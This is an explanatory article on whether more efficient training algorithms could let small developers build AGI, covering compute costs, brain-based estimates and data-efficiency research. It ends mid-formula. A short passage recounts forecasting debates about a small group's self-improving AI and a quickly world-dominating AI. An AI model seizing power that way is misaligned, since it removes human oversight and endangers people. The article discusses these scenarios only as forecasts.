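# Could more efficient algorithms put AGI within reach of small developers?

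## What would it mean for AGI to be within reach of small actors?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it, and they spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Researchers were arguing about whether a much smaller group could build it long before these companies existed. Much depends on how much arithmetic a machine needs to learn, and on how fast that amount falls as people find better methods.

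A "small actor" here means an individual, an academic group, a volunteer project or a start-up that can spend between a few thousand and about ten million dollars on training a model. Definitions of AGI vary. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, sets a demanding test in which the system could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention.

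### Training, running and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. The parameters start out random. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It does this trillions of times. Developers call this first stage pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, the model learns from worked examples and from trial and error on set tasks.

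One arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, is a FLOP. The total over a whole training run is the model's training compute. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the amount: six FLOP for each parameter, for each word or piece of a word in the training text. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer pretrained it on about 15 trillion pieces of text. Six times 37 billion times 15 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ estimated for the model in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in the field, and most of the public figures on training compute come from it.)

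Running a finished model takes far less computation than training it. To produce each token (a short piece of text), a model needs about two FLOP for each parameter it uses, which comes to about 74 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-R1. The model would have to produce more than 50 trillion tokens before running it had taken as much computation as training it.

A model's ability depends on its training methods as well as its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but outperformed it because OpenAI had better post-training methods by then. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. If algorithmic efficiency improves enough, a budget that now pays for only a toy model might one day be enough to train AGI.

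### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into dollars with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price of one chip for one hour

Peak speed is the maximum speed the manufacturer specifies. For the Nvidia H800, the chip in Denain and Wu's calculation, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same as for the better-known H100. Real runs achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for trial-and-error learning. They also assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which suits runs from 2024 and 2025.

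At a quarter of peak speed, one chip does about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so at two dollars an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The favourable ends of both ranges would nearly double that figure, and the unfavourable ends would cut it by more than half. Someone renting in late 2026 may get more for a dollar, because chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Whether rents fall as fast depends on demand.

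"The frontier" means the most capable models of the day and the companies that make them. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of late 2026 probably use between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

These numbers are rough because developers seldom publish their compute and outsiders must estimate it from limited evidence. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used company comments suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. In Epoch AI's database of models, even estimates labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and those labeled "speculative" by a factor of thirty. These errors matter little for the comparison with small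 budgets because the gaps are larger than the errors.

At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, Grok 4's training run comes to about $1.1 billion. The actual cost was probably lower, because a company that owns its chips does not pay a rental provider's profit margin. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the most expensive training run to date, spreading the price of the hardware over its working life and adding energy. It puts the record at hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

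The table applies the formula to three budgets that cover the range of small actors. For comparison, it also includes Grok 4 and the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips.

| Budget | What it rents | Training compute | Grok 4 used | Same work on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8 chips for 26 days | 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 110,000 times as much | 12 seconds |
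| $1 million | 700 chips for a month | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,100 times as much | 20 minutes |
| $10 million | 7,000 chips for a month | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 110 times as much | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The gap is huge, but the ten million dollars in the bottom row still buys about as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1 took, and that model came close to OpenAI's best on some benchmarks when it appeared. GPT-4, the most capable model anywhere when it finished training in 2022, took between four and five times as much. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could do more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month.

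However, the table understates a small actor's costs because it includes only a single run that works the first time. Companies spend most of their research computing budgets on small experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing bill in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12 and 23 percent. If a small actor had to spend the same share on other work as OpenAI did, it would have about one million of its ten million dollars left for the final run.

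A small developer would also need people to do the work. In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost. Volunteers and doctoral students are cheaper.

Professional companies like Z.ai and MiniMax, which have roughly a tenth of a frontier developer's compute, are better called compute-poor labs than small actors in the sense used here. In the twelve months that Denain and Wu examined for each, Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing and MiniMax spent $141 million. A cheap and impressive model from one of these labs is weak evidence about what a university group could do.

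### An old expectation about small groups

If AGI came within reach of small actors, the situation would resemble what some of the first people to worry about AGI once expected. The best known of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In the scenario as Byrnes retells it, a small team with very little hardware builds a system that improves its own design and goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. This was commonly called a "brain in a box in a basement". The team's success depends on scarce insight, which would let it manage with ordinary computers and which no amount of hardware could replace.

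Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, expected AGI to come from a large industry rather than a small group. He predicted that AI would make the world economy double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. On that view, weaker systems are useful and profitable well before AGI arrives, and they attract investors who pay for bigger systems. A small group that set out to build AGI would find thousands of well-funded people already working on every promising idea.

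The two men's views have sometimes been misreported. As Christiano put it, Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from "a small group rather than a large industry". Byrnes cites this remark along with another, in which Christiano applied the words "improbable and crazy" to a stronger scenario, where a small group's AI quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. One can find that scenario absurd and still think that a small group might build AGI. Byrnes's post also originally said that Christiano had called the small-group view a failed prediction. A commenter objected that Christiano had mentioned it only as a view Yudkowsky held, next to a different prediction that really had failed. The commenter had a point, since a forecast about who will build AGI cannot fail until somebody builds it. The post now says that Christiano raised the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment.

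Events so far look much more like Christiano's picture. Ten years ago the most expensive training run cost less than a million dollars, according to Poleg's chart, so a well-funded small actor could have paid for it. Developers then found that the same basic methods, neural networks trained on large amounts of data, kept improving with more compute, and they added compute as fast as they could raise the money. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that includes the cost of serving customers. A one-gigawatt data center, about the scale of the largest today, costs $38 billion before it opens.

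Some people, including Byrnes, still hold the older view. Byrnes does so because he thinks there may be a far more efficient way of learning that no one has discovered, though he knows that most AI safety researchers find the idea slightly funny.

### Inventing, reproducing and running

"Within reach" can mean three different things, and they call for very different amounts of money and skill.

A small actor might invent AGI first. This was Yudkowsky's scenario, and it is the hardest to bring about. The group would have to find the method, pay for the failed experiments along the way, and finish before companies with a hundred or a thousand times its compute.

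Or it might reproduce AGI some years after a large company has built it, by training its own system. This is easier because the group knows AGI can be built and can learn much of the method from published papers, rumours and former employees, so it should be able to skip a good part of the exploration. Denain and Wu looked for this saving in their figures and found mixed evidence. MiniMax put a larger share of its computing into final runs than OpenAI did, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A group that does this has trained its own model, but it relies on learning that somebody else paid for.

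The remaining possibility is to run a copy of an AGI that others have trained. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, or a thief leaks them, anyone with enough chips to hold the model can use it. Many people could then have AGI without any advance in training efficiency. Whether this happens depends on what companies release and how well they guard the rest. Better algorithms could affect whether small actors can invent or reproduce AGI, and the debate is mainly about those two possibilities.

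The argument that small actors could build AGI starts from the falling price of any fixed ability. If chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost ten million dollars in about twelve years, and better algorithms would shorten the wait. The human brain learns everything a person knows on about twenty watts, which suggests that the price could fall much further. AGI is a fixed ability in this sense, so once it can be built at all, the cost should keep falling until a university department can afford it, and then perhaps a hobbyist.

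However, large developers get the same chips and can use the same ideas. If an improvement helps everyone equally, as Epoch AI puts it, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". Some improvements help most in the largest runs, and testing new ideas also takes compute, so large companies may well gain more than small ones. If this argument is right, small actors will keep reaching levels of ability that frontier developers reached years earlier. They would then have only a slim chance of inventing AGI, though they might reproduce it after much larger companies had already had it for some time.

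## What does the brain's twenty-watt budget show about the cost of intelligence?

The human brain runs on about twenty watts. In 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, a newborn can become a surgeon or a mathematician. Over that time the brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours of energy, which would cost roughly $560 as electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, renting the hardware for Grok 4's training run would have cost about $1.1 billion.

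People who expect AGI to become cheap often argue from the brain's low power use. The brain is generally intelligent, since human abilities are the standard for AGI. It uses about twenty watts, and it learned most of what it knows. Brains and machines are both physical systems, so in principle a machine could learn as much on as little power.

This works as an argument about what is possible. Rejecting it would require believing that thought depends on something non-physical, or on a property of living tissue that no machine could have. But the argument leaves open whether anyone can design such a machine, how long that would take, and whether the machine could run on the kind of chips that developers can rent.

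### Energy and computation

Twenty watts is a measure of power, but a small developer mostly pays for computation. The brain might use little power because it learns with few operations, in which case a program that learned the same way would be cheap to train on ordinary chips. Or the brain might perform a huge number of operations using neurons that need almost no energy for each one, in which case a program that copied all those operations on ordinary chips would be expensive.

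Some of the brain's energy efficiency comes from its hardware. A synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, both stores information and takes part in computation. In a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train AI, most of the memory is separate from the arithmetic units, and moving data between them takes time and energy.

Energy is a small part of the cost. In the discussion below *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes supposed that chips needed a thousand times as much energy as the brain for the same calculation. They would then draw 20 kilowatts, which would cost two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, less than his local minimum wage. The number of operations the brain performs matters more.

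### Estimating the brain's computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second would let a computer do any intellectual task a brain can. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts.

The estimate Carlsmith trusted most starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Each neuron sends out an electrical pulse, called a spike, perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. If a simple model is good enough, one FLOP can represent the effect of each arrival. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs in case a more complex model is needed, which makes the range 10¹³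 to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought this range would probably also cover the processes that determine when neurons fire and how synapses change during learning, though he was less sure about learning.

He compared the result with estimates of other kinds:

| Method | What it uses | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Programs that imitate the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
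| Functional (visual cortex) | An image-recognition program, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication | The brain's signal traffic compared with that of computers | under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The least energy that computer arithmetic can use | at most 7 × 10²¹ |

Estimating the whole brain's computation from one part of it involves a lot of guesswork. The image-recognition program needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain recognises images and how much better the brain does it than the program, and he called his figures for both "very made-up".

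Only the limit method uses the brain's twenty-watt budget. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Even an ideal computer running on twenty watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. This is seven million times the figure Carlsmith settled on, so the power budget alone barely constrains the amount of computation.

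Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The true minimum could be much lower than any of his estimates. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

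All of this rests on a poor understanding of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated the worm well enough to reproduce its behaviour across a wide range of situations.

A single H100, which rents for two dollars an hour, does almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak speed, but this doesn't show that it is equivalent to a human brain. Carlsmith warns against applying his figures to actual computers in this way, because they assume that memory and connections are never the bottleneck. Someone would also have to create the software to match what the brain does.

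### The cost of a lifetime of learning

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his figure to estimate the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered six possible yardsticks from biology. The one she called the lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs between birth and about age 32:

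10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so it would need about 700,000 hours to do the whole lifetime's computation. At two dollars an hour, that costs $1.4 million, or $2.2 million at 25 percent utilisation. A well-funded small actor could pay either amount.

Frontier developers passed this total years ago. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. The largest runs of late 2026 probably use between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much. If Carlsmith's central figure is roughly right, current training methods are far less efficient than the brain, partly because they need so much more data.

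Cotra thought the methods of 2020 would need more than 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied that figure by about 1,000, which gave 10²⁷ FLOP as the middle of a very wide range. At the same prices, that would cost $1.4 billion. One reason for the increase was that the models of the time needed far more experience than a person. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of practice. She also drew on a comparison by Christiano, who found that human-made devices usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about things like faces and solid objects, which a machine would have to acquire. Cotra admitted that the exact factor was somewhat arbitrary.

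Even with this allowance, she had little confidence in the lifetime anchor, giving it a weight of 5 percent in her forecast, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Her main reason was that somebody would already have built transformative AI if so little compute were enough. AlphaStar had used 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars to train, and plenty of companies could have paid for a run many times larger.

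Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) by assuming, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that nobody yet knows how it works. In that case, the fact that no company had built transformative AI would not indicate how much the algorithm would cost to use, because no company could have run it yet.

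He also argued that Cotra had counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is already the number of FLOP a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it includes any inefficiency in using silicon chips to imitate neurons. Byrnes thinks the correction should go in the opposite direction, because imitating neurons is a wasteful way to run their algorithm. In his example, thirty neurons are wired in a loop to produce a steady rhythm. Simulating them takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who knows what the loop is for can replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

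A 2025 addition to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a real example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly struggled even on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the clock speed. Less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Under his assumptions, Byrnes thought there was more than a 25 percent chance that training would cost less than $10 million. His point about double counting answers Christiano's comparison of natural and human-made devices well, but it does not answer the evidence from GPT-3 and AlphaStar, which needed many lifetimes of experience because of the way they learned. Byrnes can set that evidence aside only because he assumes a different algorithm. The right allowance therefore depends on the method. It might be one or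 less for a developer who has the brain's algorithm, but it is large for anyone using today's methods.

For existing methods, even 1,000 now looks too low. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient every year. Five years of progress at that rate would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Grok 4 was not AGI, even though that figure is a hundred times the middle of Cotra's lifetime range.

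### Could a gaming PC run an AGI?

In 2023 Byrnes estimated what it would take to run an already trained AGI. He required the system to be as good as the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology, and assumed that people would have had about three years to make the algorithm more efficient. He gave a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090, the best graphics card on sale at the time, could run such a system at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

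Byrnes estimates the computation by Carlsmith's method but takes the lower figures, 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP for each spike that arrives. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. He would cut the requirement by perhaps another factor of 100, a number he says he has no justification for, because a program could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons.

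More surprisingly, Byrnes guessed that the brain needs only 10 gigabytes of memory, one ten-thousandth of the 100 terabytes that its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. He thought GPT-3 would fit into 100 gigabytes if compressed, and guessed that it holds a hundred times as much general knowledge as any person. One person's general knowledge would then take up about 1 gigabyte. Byrnes reckons that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a rough check, a person who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate the same amount.

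In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He left his probabilities unchanged. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so if the higher figure is right, a system running on one card would have to keep most of its knowledge somewhere else. That may be possible, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

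If Byrnes is right about how much computation an AGI needs to run, training one might not cost much more. A person's brain does about twenty times as much computation by age twenty as it does in one year of adult work. Holden Karnofsky, another Open Philanthropy researcher, put the same ratio for AI models at several hundred million. Byrnes expects the ratio for a brain-like algorithm to be closer to twenty. At his estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10⁹ seconds of learning would take 10²³ FLOP, or about $140,000 of H100 time.

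### Sparse signals and slow memory

A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, since each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others and most neurons are silent at any given moment. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a GPU imitating the brain would spend most of its time multiplying by zero, and would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match it. That rate is at the top of Carlsmith's range, and a lifetime of learning at it would cost $140 million, far more than a small developer could pay.

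The same commenter thought that memory would be a bottleneck too. A chip has to fetch the strength of a synapse from memory before using it in a calculation. Ordinary training processes many pieces of text at once, so the chip can use each number it fetches in many calculations. A single mind that has one thought after another can't reuse the numbers this way. The commenter estimated that it would have to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which would take a hundred RTX 4090s at 10¹² bytes per second each. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, estimated that training would take about a thousand GPUs, also because of memory.

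An H100 has faster memory and can fetch about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so thirty of them could meet the commenter's demand. Renting thirty for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, would cost about $17 million. That is too long to wait, so a developer would have to use more chips for less time. Byrnes calculated in 2021 that a lifetime of learning might take 140 days if the work could be spread over chips as well as AlphaStar's was. No one knows whether an undiscovered algorithm could be split up that well.

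On the memory problem, Byrnes argues that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He thinks, for instance, that hundreds of thousands of small patches in the part of the brain that handles vision each have to learn separately how to detect edges. A computer could store one edge detector and use it everywhere. The commenter replied that a program usually has to do more arithmetic to use compressed information. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses so many synapses to save arithmetic. He estimates that GPT-3 needs only a tenth as many FLOP per "thought" as the brain's language areas, although the commenter estimated that the two were about equal.

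Byrnes did later accept a related point, that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of a great many possible explanations, most of which will turn out to be wrong. He thinks this makes little difference to the computing power needed to run an AGI. But it could make a big difference to training, so a system small enough to run on a gaming PC might have needed a much larger computer to learn.

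Taking these objections into account raises the estimated cost of a lifetime of learning from about $1 million to between $10 million and $100 million, which is too expensive for almost every small developer today. If chips keep improving at the present rate, though, even a cost of $100 million would fall to $1 million in about twelve years.

Byrnes thinks the most likely way for him to be badly wrong is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and will build AGI by brute force instead.

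### Evolution's share of the bill

A calculation that starts at birth leaves out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped the brain. A developer who does not know what evolution found may have to run a search as well. Cotra's "evolution anchor" is an estimate of the computation that evolution's search took. She assumed that 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the first neurons appeared. She guessed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny, with nervous systems that did about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like those of small worms. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training run.

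Even this figure may be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a developer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the rich physical world in which animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives a slightly lower figure, 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, but no developer could perform that much computation either. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10 percent, and she thought engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations and measuring success more precisely.

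The size of the human genome suggests that evolution's discovery was fairly simple. Human DNA contains about 750 megabytes of information, and much of that concerns the rest of the body. Even if all of it described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Genes therefore cannot specify each of the brain's connections. They can provide a general layout and some rules for learning, and experience has to determine the rest. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers might work out the necessary details by trial and error. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the last stretch of research, from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligent one, will take at most about thirty person-years.

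A short answer can be very hard to find. A twelve-digit passcode fits into a few bytes, but someone guessing at random would need about 500 billion tries on average. The mouse genome is about the same size as the human one, so we can't tell from genome size how hard it was to get from a mouse's intelligence to a person's.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything as compact as the genome. Each parameter in an ordinary neural network takes part in one to a hundred operations per step. In a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, each would have to control millions of operations. With such a design, she calculated, two or three million dollars should have been enough to train a model with a tenth of a mouse's brainpower to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. By 2020 several groups had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had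 come close.

The cost of the search matters most to a small group that wants to invent AGI, because it cannot know whether the search will take five years or fifty. If somebody published or leaked a method as efficient as the brain's, a group that wanted to reproduce AGI would have to pay only for the training, which might cost between $140,000 and $140 million at today's rental prices.

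## Why do people learn from so much less data, and can machines do the same?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears about 13,000 words a day, according to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000. At those rates, a thirteen-year-old has heard between 60 and 140 million words. Researchers who compare children with machines usually use a round figure of 100 million.

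DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A token is a little shorter than a word on average, so this is roughly 100,000 times as much language as the thirteen-year-old has heard. Hearing it all at 30,000 words a day would take a million years.

If a model could learn as much from a hundred-thousandth of the text, without doing more arithmetic on each token, a pretraining run like R1's would cost about $70 instead of $7 million. But most of the methods researchers have found for learning from less text do much more arithmetic on each token, so training with them costs more.

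### What the word count leaves out

Children get a lot of information beyond the words they hear. They see and handle the things that people talk about, choose what to look at, and ask questions. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. The models learned grammar acceptably, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. Perhaps children learn those things mostly by seeing and doing.

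Giving models pictures hasn't helped so far, though. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on about as many words as a child encounters, has had one track for learning from captioned pictures and another for learning with feedback from a teacher model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the picture track beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry in the teacher track beat the text-only models. These are weak tests, because the picture track attracted only one entry in 2025 and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience of the world.

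The head start that children get from evolution may also explain much of the gap.

Language models, however, know far more facts than any person. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 has a hundred times as much general knowledge as a person. If that is about right for R1 too, R1 needed only about 1,000 times as much text for the same amount of knowledge. Adults also read, and an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds more than five million words a year, so a well-read forty-year-old may have taken in several hundred million words. On these very rough numbers, the gap is still a factor of hundreds.

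### Children get better at learning

Psychologist Michael Frank has found one difference between children and language models that might explain part of the gap in how much data they need. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Its model assumes that a child can say a word after hearing it enough times.

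In this model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If children of all ages learned the same amount each time they heard a word, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when age doubled. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds rise about 1,500-fold when age doubles. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can learn the name of an unfamiliar animal in one visit to the zoo.

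Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ was about 1.

Children may speed up because their memory and processing improve as the brain matures. They may also be learning how to learn, by using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit, so it can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the child gets more out of each new sentence without going over the old ones hundreds of times. A machine that learned like this might need less of both text and computation.

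Large language models have a version of this ability, since they can learn a new word from an example in the user's prompt. But the circuits this requires develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to earlier research cited in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). That is at least 25 times the amount of language a child receives.

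### What models learn from 100 million words

In BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first round that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from this much text, though not yet in a way that resembles how children learn.

In the 2025 round, some entries matched a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. All fell short of people on a broader set of language tests, and they did little better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world. Progress had also slowed. No entry in the 100-million-word track scored as high on the language tasks as the best version of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next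 one.

In 2024, models that made more passes over the text scored higher. The organisers therefore limited training to about ten passes, partly because well-equipped groups had too big an advantage without a limit. Under the limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in the text-only tracks. Good ideas mattered more, and they were cheap to test. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three dollars of chip time. A student could afford hundreds of such runs. However, nobody knows how many of the winning ideas would still help in a model a thousand times larger.

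### Spending computation to save text

Computation can replace a good deal of text if there is no limit on passes over the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. Just making more passes with a larger model soon stops working, because the model starts to memorise the text. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

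Kim and colleagues got further by strengthening weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was thirty times the standard one. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that this multiple would rise to 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

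The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest built on the same idea, gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text and sets no limit on compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) started from a strong baseline of eight models that each made 32 passes through the text. Its own method saves a copy of the model every two passes, then raises the learning rate so that the model moves away from that copy and settles on a different solution. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly by imitating the copy before it. At the end, the method averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that work well together.

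| Method | Text available | Tokens processed | Saving in text | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 200 million tokens | 1.6 billion | 2.1 times | $30 |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 200 million tokens | 16 billion | 3.75 times | $300 |
| Slowrun baseline, eight models | 100 million tokens | 25.6 billion | 10 times | $600 |
| q0, 256 passes | 100 million tokens | 25.6 billion | 12 times | $600 |
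| q0, 960 passes | 100 million tokens | 96 billion | 12.9 times | $2,300 |

The costs assume six FLOP per parameter per token and the rental price used earlier. The Slowrun figures are too low, perhaps by half, because those models run some of their layers five times for each token. The savings in the two experiments are not comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured theirs against a recipe that already used repeated passes over the data.

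A small developer could afford any of these runs, but the same methods would be prohibitively expensive in a large run. The 960-pass version of q0 matched an ordinary model trained on a data set of 1.29 billion tokens, but it processed 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the size of that data set. If the same ratios held for R1, its developer would need only 1.2 trillion tokens of text, but pretraining would cost about $550 million instead of $7 million.

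The brain may also use more computation to learn from less data. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a thirteen-year-old's brain has done about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an eighth of the computation in R1's pretraining, for a hundred-thousandth of the language, so the brain has done more than 10,000 times as much computation per word. The comparison is loose because most of the brain's computation went to seeing, moving and other activities. But if people learn from few words partly because they compute so much, a machine that learned the same way would cost far more than $70.

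### Larger models gain less from repetition

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts an old rule of thumb that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text. But the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to twelve passes over synthetic text, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026).

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, replaced the rule with a formula for a model's error:

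loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

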